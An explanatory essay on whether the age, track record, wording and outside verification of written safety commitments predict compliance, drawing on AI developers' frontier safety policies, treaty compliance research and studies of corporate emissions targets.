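# Do the Age and Track Record of a Written Safety Commitment Predict Compliance?

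## What does it mean to keep a written safety commitment?

A written commitment is an organisation's published statement that it will or will not do something it would otherwise be free to decide. Companies publish such statements about pollution, working conditions and product safety. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have also published them about the dangers of their own models. Not all of these promises are kept, and the people who rely on them, such as regulators, investors, employees or the neighbours of a chemical plant, usually have to decide how far to trust a promise well before anyone knows whether it will be kept.

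A few things are visible in advance: how old the promise is, how the company treated its earlier promises, how precise the wording is, and whether outsiders check compliance. Whether any of this helps predict compliance is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as keeping a promise.

### Why companies make promises they could avoid

The plainest reason to keep a written safety commitment is reputation. A company earns goodwill when it publishes a promise, but most of the burden of keeping it comes later. If the company breaks the promise, the public can hold that against it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the AI developer Anthropic's safety policy, Williams and Freund argue that the company's promise to pause made releasing a model without adequate protections a greater risk to its reputation.

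Promises can also prevent laws or lead to them. In July 2023 seven companies agreed a set of voluntary AI safety commitments with the Biden administration, and Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, could not yet tell whether these would advance regulation or block it. Sixteen companies signed another set in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the developer xAI, said that this set would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. By contrast, when six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

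Inside the company, staff who worry about their own product and investors who worry about lawsuits can see from a promise that somebody has set a limit. A public promise also lets competitors see what the company will do, which matters because a precaution that delays a product is easier to take if competitors take it too. Anthropic, for instance, promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards where these work better and cost about the same. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a "race to the top".

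These motives give companies different incentives to keep a promise after making it. A promise made to head off a law has achieved its purpose once legislators lose interest, while one meant to coordinate rivals works only as long as the rivals believe it.

### Four ways a commitment can end

Suppose a paint maker promises in 2020 to take lead out of all its paints by the end of 2025. If it does so on time, the commitment counts as kept. If two industrial paints still contain lead in January 2026, the commitment counts as missed. If the company withdraws the target in 2023, or stops mentioning lead in its annual reports, the commitment counts as dropped. If the company replaces the promise in 2024 with a new one, such as halving the lead content by 2030, the original commitment counts as revised.

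A company that rewrites its target in February 2026, after the deadline, has already missed it. But a revision does not necessarily count against a company. Few people would object if the paint maker had brought its date forward to 2023.

An observer may also learn very little from a kept commitment. A commitment is tested only when keeping it means giving up something the organisation wants. If nobody wants to buy leaded paint any more, a paint maker can easily keep its promise not to sell it, and this doesn't show what the company would do under pressure. AI developers that promised to hold back dangerous models were in roughly this position for some time, because they had none to hold back. As late as April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), stated that even the company's most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe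 risks in areas such as biological weapons or cybersecurity.

An example shows how much it matters how pledges are counted. Suppose a company made ten pledges, of which it kept four, missed two, dropped two and revised two, and then met both revised pledges in their easier wording.

| Treatment of dropped and revised pledges | Count | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the dropped, count the revised as kept | 6 of 8 | 75% |
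| Leave out both | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Count the dropped as missed, leave out the revised | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Count both as missed | 4 of 10 | 40% |

If two of the four kept pledges required no sacrifice from the company, excluding them as well lowers the strictest rate to two in eight, or 25%. All of these figures are true, but a company that writes its own progress report has an obvious reason to prefer the one in the top row. Counting dropped pledges as missed seems fair in most cases, because a company that had reached its target would normally want people to know. Revised pledges are harder to classify, and doing so probably requires comparing the old wording with the new.

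### Three meanings of age

People who call a commitment "old" may mean that the organisation adopted it long ago, that the organisation was among the first to join a scheme, or that the commitment must soon be met. Only the time since adoption is age in the strict sense, and a commitment can easily be old in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose an industry scheme opened in 2005. In 2026, a founding member with a target for 2040 has a 21-year-old commitment and 14 years left to meet it. A firm that joined in 2021 with a target for 2027 has a five-year-old commitment and one year left. If the newer member fails and the founder has not yet failed, that alone doesn't show whether the commitment's age, the time of entry or the near deadline made the difference.

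The age of an AI safety commitment is hard to measure because companies keep rewriting their policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy in its index *Published company policies*, starting in September 2023. The policy is more than three years old, but some of the promises in it date from 2026. So it makes more sense to date each promise than the whole document.

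The other complication is that many of these promises have no due date. Some do. For example, Anthropic aimed to have, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method of finding ways around its own safeguards that was at least as good as the outside participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, though the company describes its roadmap goals as non-binding. But a promise not to release a dangerous model without protections takes effect when a model becomes dangerous, which has no scheduled date.

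### Track record, wording and outside checks

An organisation's track record is how its earlier commitments turned out when something tested them. A company that has kept twenty promises without ever having to give anything up for them therefore has hardly any track record.

A commitment is specific to the extent that its wording lets an outsider tell whether the organisation kept it. Two policies quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) differ widely in this respect. xAI's policy requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test before release. Google DeepMind's policy accepts a model if, among other things, the company judges that safeguards have reduced the danger to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk". Anyone with access to xAI's test could check the result, but only Google DeepMind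 can say what level it considers appropriate. A specific commitment can still be lenient. xAI also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, which is checkable but allows a model to be dishonest almost half the time on that test.

Vague wording seems to be the more common problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers and found a median score of about 18%. One of its criticisms is that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether the companies have kept them.

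External verification means that a party the organisation does not control checks compliance. This verification can be partial. For example, under Anthropic's policy as of February 2026, a third party reviews each year whether the company followed its main procedures, but Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress towards them.

When nobody checks, a company can adopt a commitment for the credit it brings and change nothing in practice. This is called symbolic adoption, an idea that goes back to a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. *Institutionalized Organizations* argued that organisations often take on formal structures (offices, procedures, written policies) because others regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Following the formal rules strictly might get in the way of the work,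 so organisations keep the rules, carry on as before, and avoid inspecting too closely. This doesn't require anyone to lie. The staff who write the policy may believe in it even if those who run the plant have never read it. A symbolic adopter may even keep its commitment, if the wording is loose enough for unchanged practice to satisfy it.

Additionality is the part of an improvement that would not have happened without the commitment. Suppose a factory pledges to cut its emissions by 20% in five years and does so, while similar factories that made no pledge cut theirs by 15% because cleaner fuel became cheaper. If those factories are a fair comparison, the pledge accounts for 5 percentage points. A missed commitment can have more additionality than one that was kept. If a second factory pledges a 30% cut and manages only 20%, while comparable factories without a pledge manage 5%, it has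 missed its target, but its pledge accounts for 15 percentage points.

### How a frontier safety policy works

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. A frontier safety policy is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September.

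The core of a written safety commitment is a conditional promise, and OpenAI's version of April 2025 is a fairly clear example. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. OpenAI is concerned with harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

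OpenAI runs evaluations during development and before release to determine a model's capability level, trying to bring out everything the model can do. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends what protections the model needs. A High model must have security controls during development and protections against misuse before OpenAI releases it to the public. A Critical model must have safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

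OpenAI promises not to release a High model if the safeguards are missing. For Critical models, it also promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. A promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready is called a pause clause. The clause for Critical models requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, not to have them in place, although OpenAI separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations.

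OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The April 2025 text was about sixteen months old by then, and OpenAI was rewriting it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Other developers' policies follow the same outline but differ in their terms. Amazon promises not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot contain, while Microsoft promises to pause development as well. Some policies contain a competitor clause, which makes safeguards conditional on what rivals do or lets the developer lower them in response. Anthropic's policy had one in a footnote for years before the company dropped its pause clause in February 2026. In December 2025 METR compared twelve policies and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions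 for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had provisions for changing the policy.

### Who has a policy, and what the Seoul signatories promised

The twelve developers on METR's list were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers on evidence up to June 2026, lists no published policy for three Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) or for the French company Mistral.

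Most of the twelve policies came after a joint promise. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later.

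Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, but not all of them did. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also requires signatories to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Someone, whether an outsider or not, must be able to assess whether a model has crossed them. Signatories must explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds and what they will do if a model exceeds them. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

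The Seoul text contains two different promises. Anyone could check whether a company published a framework on time. The promise not to build or release a model can be tested only if a model crosses a threshold that the company itself set. The company may later change that threshold, because the text says signatories' approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish updates and give their reasons.

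## Why might a commitment's age say anything about whether it will be kept?

A safety rule that a company has followed for twenty years seems more dependable than one it announced last month, because the company has had twenty years in which to break the older rule and hasn't. This inference is often reasonable, but its strength depends on why the rule lasted. The company may have grown attached to the rule over the years, been serious about it from the beginning, or never had a reason to break it.

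### Survival and hazard

Statisticians describe how long things last with two functions. Let T be the age at which an organisation breaks or drops a commitment. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, or roughly the share of commitments that still stand at age t. The hazard is the rate at which commitments end at age t among those that have lasted that long:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

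Here f(t) is the rate at which commitments end at age t, as a proportion of all the original commitments. Suppose organisations make 100 pledges, 40 of them still stand at the start of the tenth year, and 4 end during that year. For that year f is 4%, S is 40% and the hazard is 10%. Survival can never increase with age, but the hazard can rise or fall. The hazard is the measure to use when judging whether an old commitment is more likely than a new one to last the coming year.

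A falling hazard might mean that each commitment becomes less likely to be broken as it ages. A paint maker that has taken lead out of its products has probably refitted its plant and dropped its old suppliers, so going back to lead would cost money. Its staff are used to the new recipes, and the people who check for lead will object if someone proposes bringing it back.

The hazard, meaning the chance that a surviving commitment ends in a given year, stays constant if threats arrive from outside at random and nothing inside the organisation changes. If the hazard is 10%, a new commitment has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. One that has already lasted ten years still has a 10% chance of ending in the next year, so its age doesn't help predict whether it will last.

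The risk that a commitment will be broken can also rise with age. A company that promises to cut its emissions every year will usually make the cheapest cuts first, so each further cut costs more. The executive who championed the promise may retire, and a successor gets little credit for keeping someone else's word. Markets and technology may change until the promise no longer suits the business. In such cases, an old commitment deserves less trust than a new one. A single commitment may well go through more than one of these phases, for example if a company keeps it out of habit for a decade and then it suddenly becomes more expensive to keep.

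### How sorting produces a falling hazard

Records of how many commitments end at each age don't settle which of these is happening, because a falling hazard can come from sorting alone. Suppose that half of all commitments are sound, with a 5% chance each year that the organisation drops them, and half are fragile, with a 40% chance. These chances never change. Out of 1,000 new commitments, 500 of each kind, the numbers develop like this:

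| Year | Sound, at start of year | Fragile, at start of year | Dropped during the year | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 225 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 475 | 300 | 144 | 18.5% |
| 3 | 451 | 180 | 95 | 15.0% |
| 4 | 429 | 108 | 65 | 12.0% |

The average hazard nearly halves, although no single commitment has become any safer. Most of the fragile ones have simply gone.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for an observer who can't tell the two kinds apart. The observer multiplies the initial probability of each kind by the probability that a commitment of that kind would last three years, then divides by the total. A sound commitment lasts three years with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, and a fragile one with probability 0.60³ = 0.216. So:

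P(sound | lasted three years) = (0.5 × 0.857) / (0.5 × 0.857 + 0.5 × 0.216) ≈ 0.80

The chance that the organisation drops the commitment in the fourth year is then 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 40% = 12%.

The effect is well known in the study of mortality. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's ruses*, pointed out that the members of a group at highest risk tend to leave it first, whether they are people, animals or machines, so the pattern for the whole group can differ surprisingly from the pattern for any member. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, imagine a trial in which half of the patients carry an undiscovered genetic factor that makes their death rate five times that of the others. Each patient's risk stays constant, but the death rate of the untreated group falls steadily because the carriers tend to die sooner. After five units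 of time, only 21 of the group's 173 survivors carry the factor.

Bartlett and colleagues note that sorting distorts the average less when the event is rare or the hidden differences are modest. If the two kinds of commitment had hazards of 5% and 10%, the average would fall only from 7.5% to 7.3% in three years. When the differences are large, sorting can hide a real deterioration. If every commitment in the original example, sound or fragile, became one percentage point riskier each year, the average hazard would still fall from 22.5% in the first year to about 15% in the fourth.

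For prediction alone, it may not matter much whether old commitments are safer because they grew stronger or because the weak ones dropped out. In the example above, an investor who knows only that a pledge is three years old is right to put its hazard at 12%. But the reason matters a great deal to anyone who wants to make commitments last. Suppose a regulator reads the table as evidence that commitments grow stronger over three years, and therefore forbids companies to drop a new pledge before then. The fragile half of the pledges will still be in force when the ban ends, so companies will drop 22.5% of all the pledges in the fourth year, not 12%.

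A "sound" commitment may have a low hazard because the company is conscientious, or because the promise is so easy to keep that nobody would bother to break it.

### Why untested years are weak evidence

In the example, fragile commitments had a 40% chance of failing each year, so three years was a fairly severe test. Many safety commitments are tested much less. A promise to stop production after a serious accident applies only if one happens, and some AI developers' policies were in place for years before any model reached their thresholds.

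Suppose a commitment has a 10% chance of being tested each year. Sound commitments break in 10% of tests and fragile ones in 80%, and an observer again starts out thinking the two kinds are equally likely. At the start, the chance that the commitment breaks at its next test is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 80% = 45%.

Three years now pass and the commitment stands. In any one year a sound commitment breaks with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and a fragile one with a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. They get through three years with probabilities of 0.99³ = 0.970 and 0.92³ = 0.779. By Bayes' rule:

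P(sound | three years without a break) = (0.5 × 0.970) / (0.5 × 0.970 + 0.5 × 0.779) ≈ 0.555

The chance of a break at the next test is 0.555 × 10% + 0.445 × 80%, or about 41%, only four percentage points lower than before the three clean years.

Compare an observer who knows that the organisation has faced one test and passed it. A sound commitment passes with a probability of 90% and a fragile one with a probability of 20%:

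P(sound | one test passed) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The chance of a break at the next test drops to 0.82 × 10% + 0.18 × 80%, or about 23%. After a second pass it would be about 13%.

Each year without a break multiplies the odds that the commitment is sound by 0.99/0.92, or about 1.08, while each test passed multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. It therefore takes between 20 and 21 unbroken years to provide as much evidence as one passed test. Unbroken years are weaker evidence because they may not include a test. In this example, the probability that a three-year record without a break contains no test is about 83%. An observer who knows that no test has occurred should keep their estimate at 45%, however old the commitment is.

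All these figures depend on how often the commitment is tested. If it were tested in nine years out of ten, three years without a violation would lower the chance of failure at the next test to about 12%. Age is therefore useful mainly as a rough substitute for the number of tests passed, when nobody has counted them. The calculation also assumes that outsiders would notice a violation, and that the next test will be about as costly as the earlier ones. For example, a company that gave up a small contract to keep its commitment might still not give up its best-selling product.

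### Old commitments as a sample

Sorting also causes a problem for researchers who study only the commitments that exist today. Organisations have already dropped many of the weaker ones, which no longer appear on company websites or in the membership lists of industry schemes. Treating the surviving commitments as representative of all those ever made is survivorship bias.

In the first example, a researcher who arrives after three years finds 537 of the original 1,000 commitments. About 80% of them are sound, compared with 50% at the start. If the researcher follows them for a year and reports that organisations drop 12% of such commitments annually, the figure is correct for three-year-old commitments but much too low for new ones. Studying the past record of the 537 would be even more misleading, because the sample includes only commitments that survived and so would show that none had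 ended.

The same bias can make an irrelevant feature seem to explain why commitments survive. For example, 90% of the surviving commitments might name a responsible executive. That figure means little without knowing what share of the 463 dropped commitments also named one. If that share is also 90%, naming an executive made no visible difference.

Researchers can correct for this by listing commitments when organisations adopt them and following every one, including those that disappear. Even then, a company that expects to fail a test next year may rewrite its promise now. The old promise is then recorded as never broken, and the commitments that remain look more reliable than they are. Researchers should therefore record revisions separately and note whether a test was approaching.

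### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

Political scientists have argued for decades over a version of this problem in treaties. States usually comply with the treaties they sign, which may be because signing constrains them or because they sign only treaties that require what they already intended to do.

In the early 1990s a group of scholars that included Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young concluded from states' good record of complying with treaties that enforcement mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that states choose their treaties. They imagined a school district whose orchestras have cut rehearsals by 75%. A school board member counts wrong notes at concerts there and in a rival district that has made no cuts, finds about the same number, and decides that rehearsals are useless.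 But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, which a count of wrong notes would not reveal.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need stronger punishment to hold. In a model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

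The historical cases mostly fit the argument that states comply when a treaty requires little change. An early arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze missile launchers at about the existing level. Most of the reductions in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and several signatories built ships well over the limits. Some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit less well, since they made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so past Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without those treaties. The argument implies that a long record of compliance with any kind of commitment may show only that the commitment required little change.

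Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, looked for a treaty effect that would survive this objection. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which obliges them to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports and other current transactions. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF rarely punishes violations. Using data on 133 countries and controlling for economic conditions, Simmons found that countries bound by Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions. The difference in likelihood peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restriction. After five years, the estimated risk was 3.5% for a bound country and 5.8% for an unbound one, and after six years the difference had almost disappeared.

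One of these results is a clear case of a falling hazard, though time is measured from the last restriction rather than from the signature. Simmons attributes the fall to a real strengthening of the commitment, as governments dismantle the offices that once controlled foreign exchange and businesses adjust to free payments. On this account, the treaty matters most in the early years, when compliance is fragile and inertia does not yet sustain it. Sorting could also explain at least some of the fall, since countries with a weak attachment to free payments would restrict again early. Inertia also did not stop Singapore from imposing a restriction in 1997, during a financial crisis, after about two decades under Article VIII without one.

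von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same data and found that much of the change in behaviour came before the signature. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years beforehand. The IMF generally encouraged countries to sign only once they had removed most of their restrictions. Even long before signing, future signatories restricted less than countries that never signed.

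Some differences between signatories and non-signatories, such as a government's attachment to free markets, are hard to measure. To account for them, von Stein estimated one equation for the decision to sign and separate ones for restrictions among signatories and non-signatories. An ordinary regression gives a fair estimate of the treaty's effect if the unmeasured influences on signing are unrelated to those on restricting. But if whatever makes a government keen to sign also makes it reluctant to restrict, the two sets of influences are negatively correlated and an ordinary regression overstates the treaty's effect. For signatories, the estimated correlation was about −0.53. With this correction, the treaty reduced the risk of restrictions by 13 points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing later. Selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect in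 the ordinary estimates.

On this view, Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Joining takes enough effort to deter governments that are unlikely to comply, so membership helps predict whether a country will comply even if it does little to restrain that country. Von Stein adds that the commitment seems to have little force if the conditions that led a state to sign have changed. If so, an old commitment could suddenly become more likely to be broken when its original circumstances disappear, however well it had been kept until then.

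Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a promise damages a government's reputation, governments that expect to break it will stay away, so a treaty that constrains will also screen. A government may also change its behaviour before signing to make sure it can comply, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the early change. This seems logically right, and it means that evidence of screening cannot by itself rule out constraint.

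Simmons and Hopkins also pointed out that one variable in von Stein's signing equation predicted signature almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable. Most of the gap between the two sets of results came from choices other than the correction for selection, especially how each model handled the passage of time. When Simmons and Hopkins ran the new model, the effect in the first year was 13.7 points without the correction and 9.8 with it.

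They then compared countries that signed with countries that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and were similar in other measured ways, including openness to foreign capital. They found matches for 42 to 47 of 66 signings. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points. This is decent evidence for some constraint. But matching can't remove unmeasured differences, and the comparison ends one year after signature, so it can't show whether the constraint grows or fades with age.

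Later evidence is less encouraging about treaties in general. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies and pooled the 82 better ones in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The exceptions were treaties on trade and finance, and treaties with enforcement mechanisms. The enforcement result fits the argument of Downs and colleagues. The dispute centres on a treaty whose Article VIII is a financial rule. Finance is one of the few areas where treaties tend to work, so the results for Article VIII may not carry over to promises about pollution or safety.

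Companies can also enter and leave voluntary commitments more easily than states can enter and leave Article VIII. A company can usually publish a safety policy without first showing that it already behaves accordingly, and it can withdraw the policy later. Because companies face so little screening, their commitments probably vary more in soundness at the start than treaty commitments do. Survival should therefore be more informative for companies than for states, provided that the commitments have faced real tests.

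## How often do companies keep voluntary pledges, and does a past miss predict another?

Many safety commitments go untested for years, but an emissions target comes due on its end date. Over a thousand companies had emissions targets for 2020. Their results give a base rate, the share of pledges that companies keep, which is a sensible starting estimate when an observer knows nothing else about a company.

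### The emissions targets that ended in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu, in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020. Of these, 633 (60.8%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) failed. The other 320 (30.7%) stopped reporting on their targets without disclosing the outcome.

The data come from CDP, a nonprofit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects climate information from companies by questionnaire. Jiang and colleagues kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of a company's Scope 1 emissions (from its own sources) or Scope 2 emissions (from the energy it buys). These targets called for an average cut of about 24%. A target counted as achieved if the company's latest report on it gave 100% progress or described it as achieved. It counted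 as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 but had not met it, and as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it earlier without having met it. They left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether, since those companies had probably stopped because of something like a takeover.

Many companies had more than one target. A company that failed any target was classed as failed, but one that achieved a target and let another disappear was still classed as achieved. The 60.8% figure therefore slightly overstates the share of companies that did everything they had promised. It also relies on companies' own reports, although the companies classed as achieved did report larger emissions cuts than those classed as failed.

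The 320 disappeared targets affect the base rate most. Some of these companies seem to have quietly abandoned a target they were going to miss, while others replaced it with a more ambitious one that ended later. For targets set in tonnes, the researchers compared the promised level with the emissions the company reported for 2020 and found that 63.2% of these companies would have missed their targets. If the same share applies to all 320, which is a guess for targets set per unit of output or revenue, about 202 of the disappeared targets were missed and 118 were met.

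| Treatment of the 320 disappeared cases | Count | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 of 721 | 88% |
| Count 63.2% of them as missed | 751 of 1,041 | 72% |
| Count all of them as missed | 633 of 1,041 | 61% |

The middle row is the best estimate of how many companies cut their emissions to the promised level. The bottom row is a better guide for someone who also expects the company to report the result. Someone looking only at published outcomes would put the failure rate at 12%, when the true figure was probably closer to 28%.

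Ambitious targets were no more likely to fail than modest ones, so companies that failed had not simply promised too much. Industry mattered more. About 14% of materials companies failed, the highest share of any sector. Only two energy companies failed, but about 39% of energy companies had targets that disappeared.

Results also differed between countries. By Jiang and colleagues' counts, about 65% of companies achieved their targets in countries with a freer press, compared with 54% elsewhere, and companies that received more media coverage on greenhouse gases did better too. But only 57% of companies achieved their targets in countries that required environmental disclosure, compared with 71% in countries that did not, mainly because more targets disappeared under mandatory disclosure (34% against 22%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may drop a target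 rather than miss it, or that companies elsewhere may report success on weaker grounds. These groups of countries differ in many other ways, so the comparisons are fairly weak evidence about the effects of a free press or a disclosure law.

### What failure cost the companies

Reputation can only make companies keep their promises if people notice when they break them. Jiang and colleagues found news coverage of only 3 of the 88 failures. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had succeeded. The researchers also found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that failed. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in explicit terms such as "failed" or "missed".

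The researchers also found little penalty for failing. Share prices and trading volumes showed no significant reaction in the days around the disclosures. Compared with companies that achieved their targets, those that failed did not face more environmental proposals from shareholders, and their media sentiment and environmental ratings did not become significantly worse. The one exception was a lower environmental score from the rating agency MSCI for companies that had failed unambitious targets. With only 88 failures in the study, a small penalty could easily have gone undetected, but a large and general one would probably have shown up.

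By contrast, media sentiment and environmental ratings both improved after companies announced their 2020 targets, although share prices did not respond. A company could therefore gain most of the reputational benefit when it announced a target and lose very little of it if it later missed the target.

The three failures that reached the news were those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, which had all admitted them in their own reports. After the headlines, shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by about 6% and 4% relative to what market movements would have predicted, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to establish that the headlines caused this. But if they did, they hurt companies that had been honest, and a company that expects to miss a target has a reason to stop mentioning it. This would help explain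 why targets disappeared from reports more than three times as often as companies admitted missing them.

Concern for reputation may be better at getting companies to keep promises that journalists follow closely, such as those of the best-known AI developers. But the emissions results show that publishing a promise isn't enough to make anyone check it later.

### Companies behind schedule

Many studies examine targets that are not yet due. In *Behind Schedule* (2023), Aldy, Bolton and colleagues studied pledges by companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large American firms. For each pledge, they drew a straight line from the starting level of emissions to the target and compared it with the company's actual direct (Scope 1) emissions. They found that 72% of companies were cutting too slowly to stay on the line when measured over ten years, and 56% when measured over the most recent three.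 The average shortfall was 5.8 percentage points, higher than the median of 3.1 because a few companies were very far behind.

These figures are much worse than the results for 2020, but they measure whether companies are on a straight-line path to their targets, not whether they met them. An electricity company that plans to close its largest coal plant in the final year will be behind the line until then and may still keep its promise. Aldy, Bolton and colleagues consider a straight line lenient, since models of national climate goals usually put the easier cuts first. That seems reasonable for a whole economy, but less so for a company with a handful of large plants. Aldy, Bolton and colleagues also compared Scope 1 emissions with each company's longest-dated target, whereas Jiang and colleagues relied on the progress that companies reported. The 72% is best read as a warning about future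 misses, and using it as the miss rate would be too pessimistic.

*Behind Schedule* also gives a reason to think that the base rate might have been lower in a more ordinary year than 2020. The average shortfall fell from 7 percentage points in 2019 to 1 in 2020, when lockdowns reduced economic activity and emissions. Some companies probably met their 2020 targets partly because of the pandemic.

Most companies also change their targets along the way. In *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) collected the targets that Russell 3000 companies published between 2000 and 2024 and found that 83% of the companies with an emissions target had revised one before it fell due. About 15% of the revisions made the target stricter, 42% made it weaker and 44% left its level unchanged. Many companies also changed the target year. PepsiCo,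 for example, announced in 2025 that it would aim for net-zero emissions by 2050 instead of 2040. If revision is this common, a starting estimate of the chance that today's wording will still apply on the due date should be much lower than 61%.

The same database shows that more than 1,000 Russell 3000 companies disclosed targets in 2023, either to CDP or in their own documents. CDP's data, the usual evidence, covered only 42% of them, and the rest may not behave like the companies that fill in questionnaires.

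### Have net-zero pledges changed anything?

A company that keeps a pledge to cut emissions might have made the same cuts without it. In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) tried to measure the effect of long-term pledges to reach net zero, mostly by 2050. Among the 1,972 large companies they examined, the number with such a pledge rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024.

Because companies choose whether to pledge, the effect of a pledge is hard to isolate. Dietz and Hastreiter found that companies with better climate management were more likely to adopt a net-zero target in the following year. They therefore matched each adopter with a similar company that had not yet adopted one, using market value, emissions, management quality, region and sector, which left 906 companies. They then compared the change in emissions after a pledge with the change at the matched companies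 over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between companies and trends that affect all of them. It can't remove the effect of a hidden change at one company around the time it pledges, such as the arrival of a new chief executive who cares about the climate.

Emissions generally fell a little more at the companies that had pledged, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. A second dataset, with better measurements for about 200 companies in the highest-emitting sectors, suggested a larger fall, but the sample was too small for matching, which weakens the evidence.

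Dietz and Hastreiter also looked at 13 management practices, such as disclosing emissions, giving a board member responsibility for climate policy, and setting an internal carbon price. A simple count of these practices showed no significant gain after a pledge, partly because companies without pledges were catching up on the basic ones. The researchers then gave more weight to rarer practices. A practice followed by n of the N companies in the sample has a weight of roughly log(N/n), so a practice found at one company in sixteen counts four times as much as one found at half of them. On this score, companies that pledged did improve relative to the others. But the improvement began the year before the pledge, at least among companies that pledged in 2021, so some of them seem to have announced a change that was already under way.

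Aldy, Toffel and colleagues got a similarly uncertain result for 257 American industrial plants belonging to 35 companies. After the parent company adopted an emissions target, a plant's emissions were an estimated 0.25% lower than they would otherwise have been, but the margin of error runs from roughly 7% lower to roughly 7% higher. They present this as an illustration, not a causal estimate.

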